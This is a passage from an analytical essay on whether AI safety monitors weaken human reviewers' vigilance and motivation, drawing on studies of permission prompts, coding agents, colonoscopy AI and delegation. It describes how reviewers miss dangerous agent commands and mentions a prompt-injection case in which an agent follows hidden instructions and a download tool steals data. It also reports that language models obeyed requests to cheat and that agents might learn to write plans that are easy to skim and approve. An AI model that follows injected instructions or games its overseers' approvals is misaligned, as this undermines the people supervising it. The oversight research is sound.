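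The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of person and AI. The bonus that applied to every image encouraged people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra money, since it rewarded them for working alone even where the AI was better. This is good evidence that the design of a payment can change how much people rely on AI. It is weaker evidence about rare errors, because Holstein and colleagues chose the images so that people did better than the AI on a third of them. A bonus tied to low confidence would also not help reviewers catch a dangerous command that a monitor passes with high confidence.

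### Making the reviewer or the developer liable

Liability works like a negative bonus. If a missed error costs the reviewer *L* in damages, checking is worthwhile when *p*(*b* + *m* + *L*) ≥ *c*. A reviewer who had to pay for all the harm would have a strong reason to check whenever the harm was large. But the AI's developer can also be held liable, which changes what both the reviewer and the developer do.

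*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models this choice. A professional, such as an architect, uses an AI's advice to decide whether to go ahead with a project that could harm other people. The professional can pay to double-check the advice, which sometimes reveals that it is unreliable. If the project does harm, the professional also suffers a private loss, whoever pays the damages. Like *m*, this loss includes concern for the people harmed, but it also includes damage to the professional's reputation.

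In De Chiara and colleagues' model, professionals have the right incentives to check the AI when they are liable. If the developer is liable instead, professionals may use the AI partly to pass on the blame, but only a liable developer has a reason to spend money on making the AI more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that holding the professional liable is better only when human checking is critical, and that the developer should be liable once the AI is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary.

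Two of their results resemble the contracting paradox. Better basic technology can end human checking while the checking is still worthwhile, and the developer can have less reason to improve the AI when people are better at checking it. They also consider making the developer liable only if the professional has checked the AI. Under that rule, the professional should carry all the liability in only a few cases, mostly ones where concern for reputation hardly affects the professional's choices. But a court would need proof that the professional had checked the AI, and the circuit-board experiment suggests that a log of opened files would not be enough.

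*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models a manufacturer that decides how many situations the AI can handle alone and an operator who must step in for the rest. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* models a user who may overestimate the AI's accuracy. Someone who expects few errors also expects to pay few damages, so liability gives the least incentive to pay attention to the reviewers who most overrate the AI.

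In a company, the employer would usually pay any damages and would still have to motivate the person doing the checking. Telling that person they are responsible may not be enough, since it did not help the physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment.

### Professional pride and the effect of payment

All these versions of the formula assume that reviewers value a check only for the errors it might find. Many professionals also want to do their work properly whatever they find. An accountant may reconcile a set of books with care even when the last fifty were in order. If *v* is the value a reviewer places on having checked properly, the condition becomes

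*p*(*b* + *m*) + *v* ≥ *c*

Since *p* does not multiply *v*, this kind of motivation does not weaken as errors become rare. A reviewer whose *v* is at least as large as *c* will check even a perfect AI, and the contracting paradox disappears. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary states that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it offers no measurements to support this. Gans, in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, starts from the fact that workers sometimes give unpaid time to tasks they enjoy. Reading a long series of harmless commands is unlikely to be enjoyable, so the motivation would have to come mostly from pride.

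Distinguishing *m* from *v* also makes the erosion argument more precise. When a monitor lowers *p*, it immediately reduces the effect of *m*, even if the reviewer's attitude hasn't changed. It reduces *v* only if the reviewer stops seeing careful checking as part of doing the job well. A fall in *v* would be a real loss of safety motivation, and it could reduce checking even where errors are still fairly common.

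Payment could cause such a loss. An outside reward can weaken a person's own reasons for doing something, which economists and psychologists call crowding out. Suppose a reviewer values a catch at $100, the error rate is 1.2% and a check costs $1. The reviewer checks without a bonus, because a check is worth $1.20. The company then offers $20 per catch, and the reviewer starts to treat catching errors as piecework, so *m* falls from $100 to $60. A check is now worth 96 cents even with the bonus, and the reviewer stops. A bonus of $50 would restore checking, but if the company later withdrew it and *m* stayed at $60, a check would be worth only 72 cents.

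The evidence that crowding out happens in AI review is indirect. The fall in hand-washing after hospitals gave up their radio badges fits crowding out, but it has other possible explanations, and the badges were a form of monitoring, not payment. Research on pay is more favourable to bonuses. Holstein and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which money significantly improved performance. They also cite Liang and colleagues, who found that the effect of money on online workers' effort depended on how interesting the workers found the task, and Ho and colleagues, who found that performance pay raised quality only in tasks where extra effort makes a difference. Crowding out could still happen among reviewers, but this evidence gives little reason to expect that a bonus would usually backfire.

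Working with AI may reduce motivation even when pay stays the same. According to Holstein and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that collaborating with AI often improved performance but could also undermine workers' intrinsic motivation. Intrinsic motivation is interest in the work itself, so the finding doesn't show whether people cared less about preventing harm.

The models also assume that reviewers can be attentive at will. In the version by Yin and colleagues, a reviewer who makes the maximum effort catches every error. But the people who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them said they tried hard and still missed defects. If they did try hard, a larger bonus might not have helped them catch more.

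## Complacency and habituation

A reviewer can want to catch every error and still miss most of them. Psychologists and human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have found several causes, and an AI monitor could worsen some and ease others. Researchers who mistake these failures of attention or skill for indifference will wrongly report a loss of safety motivation.

### How willing reviewers miss things

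People who watch for rare signals get worse at detecting them over time. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this finding to laboratory studies that Norman Mackworth began publishing in 1948. Psychologists usually study the decline with monotonous tasks lasting 40 minutes to several hours, according to *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*.

A falling catch rate may mean that reviewers can no longer tell dangerous items from harmless ones, or that they want stronger evidence before they object. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms. If *H* is the share of dangerous commands that a reviewer blocks and *F* is the share of harmless ones, the reviewer's sensitivity is

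*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve. Suppose a reviewer starts the day by blocking 80% of dangerous commands and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a *d*′ of 2.1. An hour later the reviewer blocks only 60% of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer still blocks 10% of the harmless ones, *d*′ has fallen to 1.5, and the reviewer has become worse at recognising danger. If that share has dropped to 3%, *d*′ is still 2.1. The reviewer recognises danger as well as before but has become more reluctant to object.

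Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause remains in dispute. Overload theories hold that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites supporting experiments in which more demanding tasks produced a steeper decline. Underload theories, which *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* also describes, hold that the tasks demand so little that people respond automatically and their minds wander. If overload is the problem, an AI monitor that cuts 200 prompts to ten should help a reviewer stay alert, but if underload is the problem, the reviewer may lose focus sooner with almost nothing left to do.

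Reviewers also miss dangerous commands because such commands are rare, even early in a session. Someone who has read hundreds of harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless and may read a dangerous one without seeing the danger. A monitor that removes nine out of ten dangerous commands makes them even rarer among those the reviewer sees. Missing a command this way differs from sensibly deciding to check less when checks rarely find anything, because the reviewer is still checking.

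Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that repeats without consequence. A developer who has answered forty approval prompts that all look the same may approve the forty-first before reading it. A break may not help for long if the prompts look the same afterwards.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has been reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The computer simulation in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces the findings that complacency depends on how much the automation's reliability varies and that handing control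 back to the operator from time to time can prevent it.

The word "complacency" can suggest an attitude that nobody has measured. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that apparent complacency may often result from complex decisions under uncertainty. A developer might accept the monitor's verdict on a routine file change but question it on a database command, depending on what they know about each.

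Reviewers can also lose skill. Someone who no longer reads shell scripts may eventually be unable to work out what a script would delete, even if they read it carefully.

Each of these causes leads to a prediction that a researcher could test.

| Cause of the misses | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | After a break, the reviewer catches as many errors as at the start of the session |
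| Rare targets | The reviewer catches a larger share of errors when errors become more common, even without a break |
| Habituation | The reviewer catches a danger in an unfamiliar-looking prompt but misses the same danger in the usual one |
| Automation complacency | On identical items, the reviewer misses more behind a monitor that has never failed than behind one that has failed visibly |
| Loss of skill | The reviewer misjudges a dangerous item even when someone points to it and asks whether it is safe |

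The prediction about rare targets is hard to interpret because a reviewer who weighs effort against reward would also check more when errors become common. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could make errors ten times as common and cut the reward for each catch to a tenth. The expected reward for a check would stay the same, so better detection would suggest that reviewers were responding to how often they expected errors rather than to the reward for checking.

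### One dangerous command per tester

The largest experiment on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to explain why auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

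The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of them. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

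If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. So even if having a monitor had led people to stop checking altogether, little protection would have been lost here, unless those six commands were far more harmful than the rest. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the ones it missed. This suggests that people and the classifier miss some of the same kinds of commands, although six cases are too few to show how many.

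Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been answering quickly from the start. If the decline is real, tiredness, habituation and a growing expectation that nothing would go wrong could all explain it. Falling motivation could also explain it, since the testers had little reason to care what happened to a practice environment. Giving some testers a break and others a redesigned prompt would have helped separate these explanations.

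Late in a session, the testers refused 5% of clearly dangerous commands. Without their refusal rate for harmless commands, it is impossible to tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or only less willing to object. As a rough comparison, Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of all permission prompts. Because the testers' rate was barely higher, they may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

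Developers at work might do better than the testers, because a wrong approval could not damage anything the testers owned, and developers may read more closely when the files are their own. They might also do worse, because people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing a wide gap. The developer Simon Willison (2026) nevertheless accepted its main conclusion, writing on his weblog that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. In his example, an agent follows instructions to download some files before running a test, and the download tool steals data. Even an attentive person could easily approve that command.

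The experiment's main limitation as evidence for the erosion argument is that Anthropic compared people against a classifier, rather than comparing people who had a classifier beside them with people who did not. It therefore provides a baseline for manual review, but that baseline is so low that a monitor could hardly reduce it further.

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, but this rate is weak evidence of how well they look for danger, because a developer may reject a plan that would build the wrong feature. Plans are also less frequent and more varied than permission prompts, which should slow habituation.

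Many users had already arranged to see fewer permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost anything in practice. About 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These choices were deliberate, not lapses of attention, and might mean that users cared little about safety or that they reasonably judged the prompts to interrupt too much and catch too little. Auto mode replaces very little human checking for these users.

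Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they gave the agent. Flagging could also distort the comparison if it included sessions where the classifier had blocked the attempt, because the auto mode group would then contain many sessions in which no harm occurred.

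### Confident programmers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people go wrong when judging finished code. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. Several said they chose to check less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another said that when very busy they might not notice they were checking less.

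In the experiment that followed, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which passed the automated checks, and in the remaining two it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and was explained in a comment. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task with a silent defect, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero.

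Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They readily identified the visible ones, but this is weak evidence of vigilance because the checks had to pass before they could move on. Participants were usually confident even when they had missed a silent defect. After 79% of these tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met all its requirements at four or five out of five.

Nor did participants simply stop checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the required checks, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. The 43 failures break down as follows:

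- In 34, the participant never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect.
- In five, the evidence appeared on the screen but the participant did not understand what it meant.
- In four, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

The last two groups suggest limited skill, and so do the differences by programming level. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, whereas experience with AI agents made no difference. The 34 cases without revealing evidence are harder to interpret, because a participant might not have thought of refunds or might not have cared enough to think about them. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort, which shows a lack of motivation, at least for a laboratory task.

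Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Longer checking probably helped, but some of the extra time may have been spent repairing the defect. Participants typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, which suggests that useful checking often consists of reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successes from failures. A company that judged its reviewers by how busy they looked could therefore reward those who miss defects.

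After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often, but chose more relevant ones and interpreted the results better. Anthropic's testers showed the opposite trend as their sessions went on, so detection doesn't necessarily decline with time spent on a task. Participants may have become more motivated because of the feedback, learned from it what to look for or realized that defects were common. Four of the six tasks contained a silent defect, so the experiment can't show how people behave when errors are rare.

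Participants seemed to pay closer attention only briefly after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. This is consistent with automation complacency if one success is enough to restore trust. But the 11 defects came from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

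The automated checks in this study resemble an AI monitor, because programmers may be tempted to stop looking once their code passes. One participant said they had assumed the code was correct once the checks passed. But every task had these checks, so the study can't show whether people would have looked harder without them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) criticizes oversight research more broadly for relying mostly on artificial verification tasks and indirect measures. This criticism applies to both the planted commands and the short Python exercises.

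### Doctors with the AI switched off

Colonoscopies offer evidence from ordinary work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to this rate when doctors who regularly use AI work without it.

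In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

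Lost skill, which the study's title blames, is probably the least likely explanation. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this argument to rule out a general drift over time, but it counts equally against a rapid loss of skill.

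A change in attention is a more plausible explanation. The AI was off, so the doctors could not have been relying on it in the usual sense, but they may have kept a way of looking they developed while it was on. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. Doctors who get used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less actively when the AI is off. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more favourable version, in which doctors shift their attention to other parts of the work, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

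Budzyń and colleagues assume that reliance on AI left doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it, but they measured none of the three. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Shorter inspections would have suggested less effort, while a lower detection rate in inspections of the same length would have suggested a loss of attention or skill.

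Something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried, and the patients may have been different. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. A change that affected every examination, such as a heavier workload, would lower the rate both with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The gastroenterologist Rajiv Bhuta told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried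 by The Hospitalist, that his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a sample, but he called the result "certainly a signal".

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

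| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's adjusted figure of 0.69 is below that range. The comparison is imperfect because the Norwegian measure leaves out small growths, which an inattentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

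Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit a habit of attention better than a loss of skill, which should persist until the doctor has practised again. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have largely ignored the software and never come to rely on it.

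*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal. Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as a way to generate hypotheses. Eye tracking and inspection times on AI-free days could test the attention hypothesis. Offering some doctors individual feedback could test whether they can do better when they have a reason to try.

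### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines many of these concerns into the argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent can take too many different actions to test in advance, so someone has to supervise it as it works. That person is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. They have to follow the agent's plans, tools and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, while answering a stream of approval requests. They begin to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As the agent takes over more of the work, they get less practice at the judgment that supervision requires.

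This extends the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the better an automated system works, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents could learn from the resulting approvals. If developers train agents on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make supervision even harder.

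The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people approve prompts without reading them properly. Support for a lasting decline in ability is weaker. The Norwegian trial found no such decline, and Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on early studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. They present the training loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

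They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions as they unfold, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved considerably after one round of feedback.

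Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of support for reviewers. The last column shows which problem each seems best suited to.

| Kind of support | Examples | Problem it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's; prompts ask what an approval assumes | Complacency and habituation |
| Decision design | Fewer approval requests; related actions grouped for review; automated checks first | Habituation and overload |
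| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times; planting known errors | Hidden decline from any cause, and rare targets |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in evaluating AI output | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Vigilance decline |
| Role design | Expert reviewers who don't benefit from approval; rewards for careful review | Weak motivation |

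They recommend combining several supports but do not test the combination. Some of the supports could also fail because of the same problems they are meant to address. A question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" may make a developer think the first time, but by the fiftieth the developer may click through it without thinking. Training may also have limits, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Regular practice without AI, a different remedy, seems more promising for preserving skill.

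Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks on their list, so they do not treat every AI monitor as a threat to the reviewer. A monitor that handles routine commands and leaves the reviewer five difficult decisions a day could reduce both tiredness and habituation. It could also make the reviewer complacent about everything it approves. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the reviewer has time for those five decisions and ever sees the monitor fail.

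Role design is the only category aimed mainly at motivation. It includes removing productivity targets that punish slow, careful review. Tracking reviewers could work against role design because, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, tracking is workplace surveillance, and employers could reuse the data to judge performance. For the training loop, they propose that developers compare approvals with independent measures of review quality before treating the approvals as evidence of a good result.

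## Ownership, responsibility and moral buy-in

A company that redesigns a reviewer's role usually wants the reviewer to take safety personally. That can mean at least four things, and an AI monitor could affect each differently.

| Term | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Other people can demand an explanation from the reviewer and impose consequences | Whose name is on the approval, and what the contract and the law say |
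| Felt responsibility | The reviewer believes that the outcome is partly their doing | Guilt or regret after a harm, or a high answer to "how responsible do you feel?" |
| Psychological ownership | The reviewer feels that the safety of the system is their own | Work on safety problems that nobody assigned to them |
| Moral buy-in | The reviewer accepts the safety aim as right and as binding on them | Careful checking when it costs something and nobody would notice a lapse |

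Accountability is a fact about an organisation, so a company can create it by changing a rule, but a new rule may not produce ownership, responsibility or moral buy-in, which are states of mind.

A reviewer could feel responsible for what the agent does and still sign every approval without reading what they are approving. The company could hold this reviewer accountable because their name is on every approval. If the agent wiped a customer's database, the reviewer would feel guilty and would not blame the classifier. They would score high on a questionnaire about felt responsibility but would catch no errors.

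Whether this reviewer feels ownership or accepts the aim of safety depends on why they don't read the commands. They may think that safety belongs to the team that runs the classifier, yet still expect to take the blame. They may have only half of moral buy-in, agreeing that somebody should stop dangerous commands but not feeling bound to do it themselves when busy. Or they may have concluded that the classifier reads commands better than they do, and spend the time saved investigating what it misses. Their ownership and buy-in could then both be strong, but signing off on commands they hadn't read would still mislead anyone who relied on their signature.

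People can also feel ownership without buy-in. Someone who wrote the approval checklist may guard it as their own and reject changes that would make it safer.

Psychologists have no standard scale for moral buy-in, but research on internalised motivation comes close. Self-determination theory describes how people can adopt an aim that began as someone else's demand. A new reviewer may read commands at first to avoid a reprimand, later because skipping one makes them feel guilty, and eventually because they agree that reading protects customers. Guilt still counts as controlled motivation because it is pressure people put on themselves. A reviewer who feels responsible but reads nothing may have got no further than guilt, which cannot prevent an accident if it comes only afterwards.

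*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to oversight jobs. According to the paper, people are more likely to find work motivating in itself when it gives them autonomy, a sense of competence and ties to other people. This motivation is also not quite the same as buy-in, because a reviewer can accept that checking is right and still find it dull.

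Moral identity is how central being honest, fair or caring is to a person's view of themselves. An AI monitor is unlikely to change a reviewer's moral identity in a few months, but it might change whether they see an approval as a moral matter. A reviewer who would never sign a false statement may not realize that clicking "approve" on a command they haven't read is similar to signing one.

### How ownership grows, and what a monitor takes away

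Pierce, Dirks and Kostova argue in *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* that people come to feel that something is theirs in three ways. The first is by controlling it, since people tend to regard things they can use and change as their own. The second is by knowing it closely. The paper cites the philosopher Simone Weil's observation that a gardener comes to feel, after a certain time, that the garden belongs to him. The third is by investing time, ideas and effort in it, and creating something is probably the most powerful form of this investment.

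They then apply this to jobs. They propose that autonomy and a say in decisions should build ownership because both give people control. Central authority and formal rules should weaken it, because employees who can't change anything soon learn to see nothing at work as theirs. Routine, standardised work leaves little room for anyone's own ideas. These propositions draw on philosophy, child psychology and studies of people's possessions, and the paper has no workplace data to test them.

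If the theory is right, Claude Code's auto mode could weaken ownership in all three ways. The classifier decides about most commands, so the developer has less control. The developer no longer sees those commands, so they learn less about the agent's habits, such as which folders it tends to tidy without being asked. They also put less time and thought into supervising it. A backstop that checks after the reviewer would weaken ownership much less, because the reviewer still examines every item and makes the first decision.

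However, manual approval may never have built much ownership. A developer who answers two hundred similar prompts a day can only say yes or no, learns little from commands they don't read, and contributes no ideas. A monitor therefore takes little real control away from that developer.

Companies could also give reviewers new ways to feel ownership, such as writing the rules for what the classifier blocks or investigating what it misses. But people can feel ownership of a tool, a team or an idea, and a reviewer who helped build the classifier may come to feel ownership of it rather than of the system's safety. Pierce and colleagues warn that a manager with strong feelings of ownership may refuse to share information or authority. Similarly, a reviewer who is proud of the classifier might be slow to report that it has failed.

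### Ownership and speaking up

The best evidence on how ownership affects safety comes from chemical plants. Curcuruto and Griffin (2018), in *Prosocial and proactive "safety citizenship behaviour" (SCB)*, surveyed 314 workers at four plants in Southern Europe, about three quarters of the workforce. They measured ownership with four questions about whether workers felt that safety programmes were their own concern or somebody else's, such as the supervisor's, the union's or the safety manager's. They also measured affective commitment (emotional attachment to the organisation). Workers reported how often in the past four months they had spoken up about safety and protected colleagues from risk, two kinds of safety citizenship.

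| Correlation with | Speaking up | Protecting colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological ownership of safety | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Workers' sense that safety was theirs was linked mainly to speaking up more, while attachment to the company was linked mainly to looking after colleagues more. This may be because speaking up means trying to change how things work, which people are more likely to do when they think the matter is theirs to change, whereas they can protect a colleague without believing that.

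If a monitor weakened reviewers' sense of ownership but not their attachment to the company, they might keep helping new colleagues and warning each other about risky agents while raising fewer objections to the company's use of agents.

The effect would probably be modest. In Curcuruto and Griffin's statistical model, a fall of one standard deviation in ownership was associated with a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in speaking up, or roughly 0.3 points on their scale from 0 to 4. The model explained only 8% of the differences in speaking up and 10% of those in protecting colleagues. Whether people raise concerns therefore depends mostly on other factors, perhaps how confident they are or how their boss reacted the last time they spoke up.

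The survey is also weak evidence about causes. All the answers come from a single questionnaire, and workers who often speak up may come to feel that safety is theirs because they have put effort into it, as the theory of ownership would predict. Curcuruto and Griffin concluded that a good safety climate increases ownership, which in turn leads workers to speak up more. But climate and speaking up were almost unrelated in their data (0.03), and the indirect effect they report, about 0.12, is twice the product of its two steps (0.21 × 0.28 ≈ 0.06). The link between ownership and speaking up is better supported than their account of where ownership comes from.

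### Pressing the button

A reviewer's control can shrink even when they still make the final move. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing what happens. They asked 13 people at a French aerospace laboratory, none of them an expert at controlling aircraft, to supervise a simulated flight and steer around other planes. The automation always detected the conflict. The rest of the work varied:

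- The participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out.
- The automation chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button.
- The automation chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The automation did everything while the participant watched.

After each block of trials, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. These ratings fell with every step up in automation. As an indirect measure, Berberian and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the delay between an action and its result, which people tend to perceive as shorter when the action is voluntary. The estimates grew longer as automation increased, except when the true delay was only three quarters of a second.

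Participants felt less like the cause of what happened when they only pressed the button than when they had also chosen and set the heading, even though nothing happened in either case until they pressed it. A reviewer who approves an agent's plan is in much the same position as someone who only presses the button, with the final say but no part in making the decision.

The participants were right to feel less like the cause, since they had done less. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone tried less hard or missed more failures, and Berberian and colleagues left the link with performance to future research. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, other researchers have proposed that a lost sense of agency is one reason operators struggle to take over when automation fails. The paper also links the sense of agency to feelings of responsibility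 and regret.

Reviewers might feel more responsible for a decision if they had more choices. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives. An approval screen usually offers two, but it could also let reviewers edit the command, narrow its scope or ask for a safer version, which would give them a part in the decision. Another experiment in the same paper found that people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. Developers who direct a team of agents may also feel less agency, even without a monitor.

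### Delegation and conscience

People may also find it easier to do wrong through a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people roll a die in private and earn one cent for each point they report, so they can earn more by reporting a higher number than they rolled. In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine do it, and the way they instructed the machine varied. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who delegated were nearly the same.

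| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's moral discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. It is hard to write "if I roll a 2, report a 6" without noticing that it is a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the machine to misreport rolls without explicitly telling it to.

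The 15% figure makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accurate end, as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main results still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

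In a later study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, far fewer than with the dial. This complicates the explanation, because ordinary language also lets people be vague. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, so the form of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives it.

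About half of the people refused to cheat fully when told to, even though they would have earned more by obeying, whereas the language models nearly always obeyed. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and explicit prohibitions made them obey less often, so the gap may be smaller now. It still suggests that a company that replaces a human checker with AI could lose someone who might refuse for reasons of conscience.

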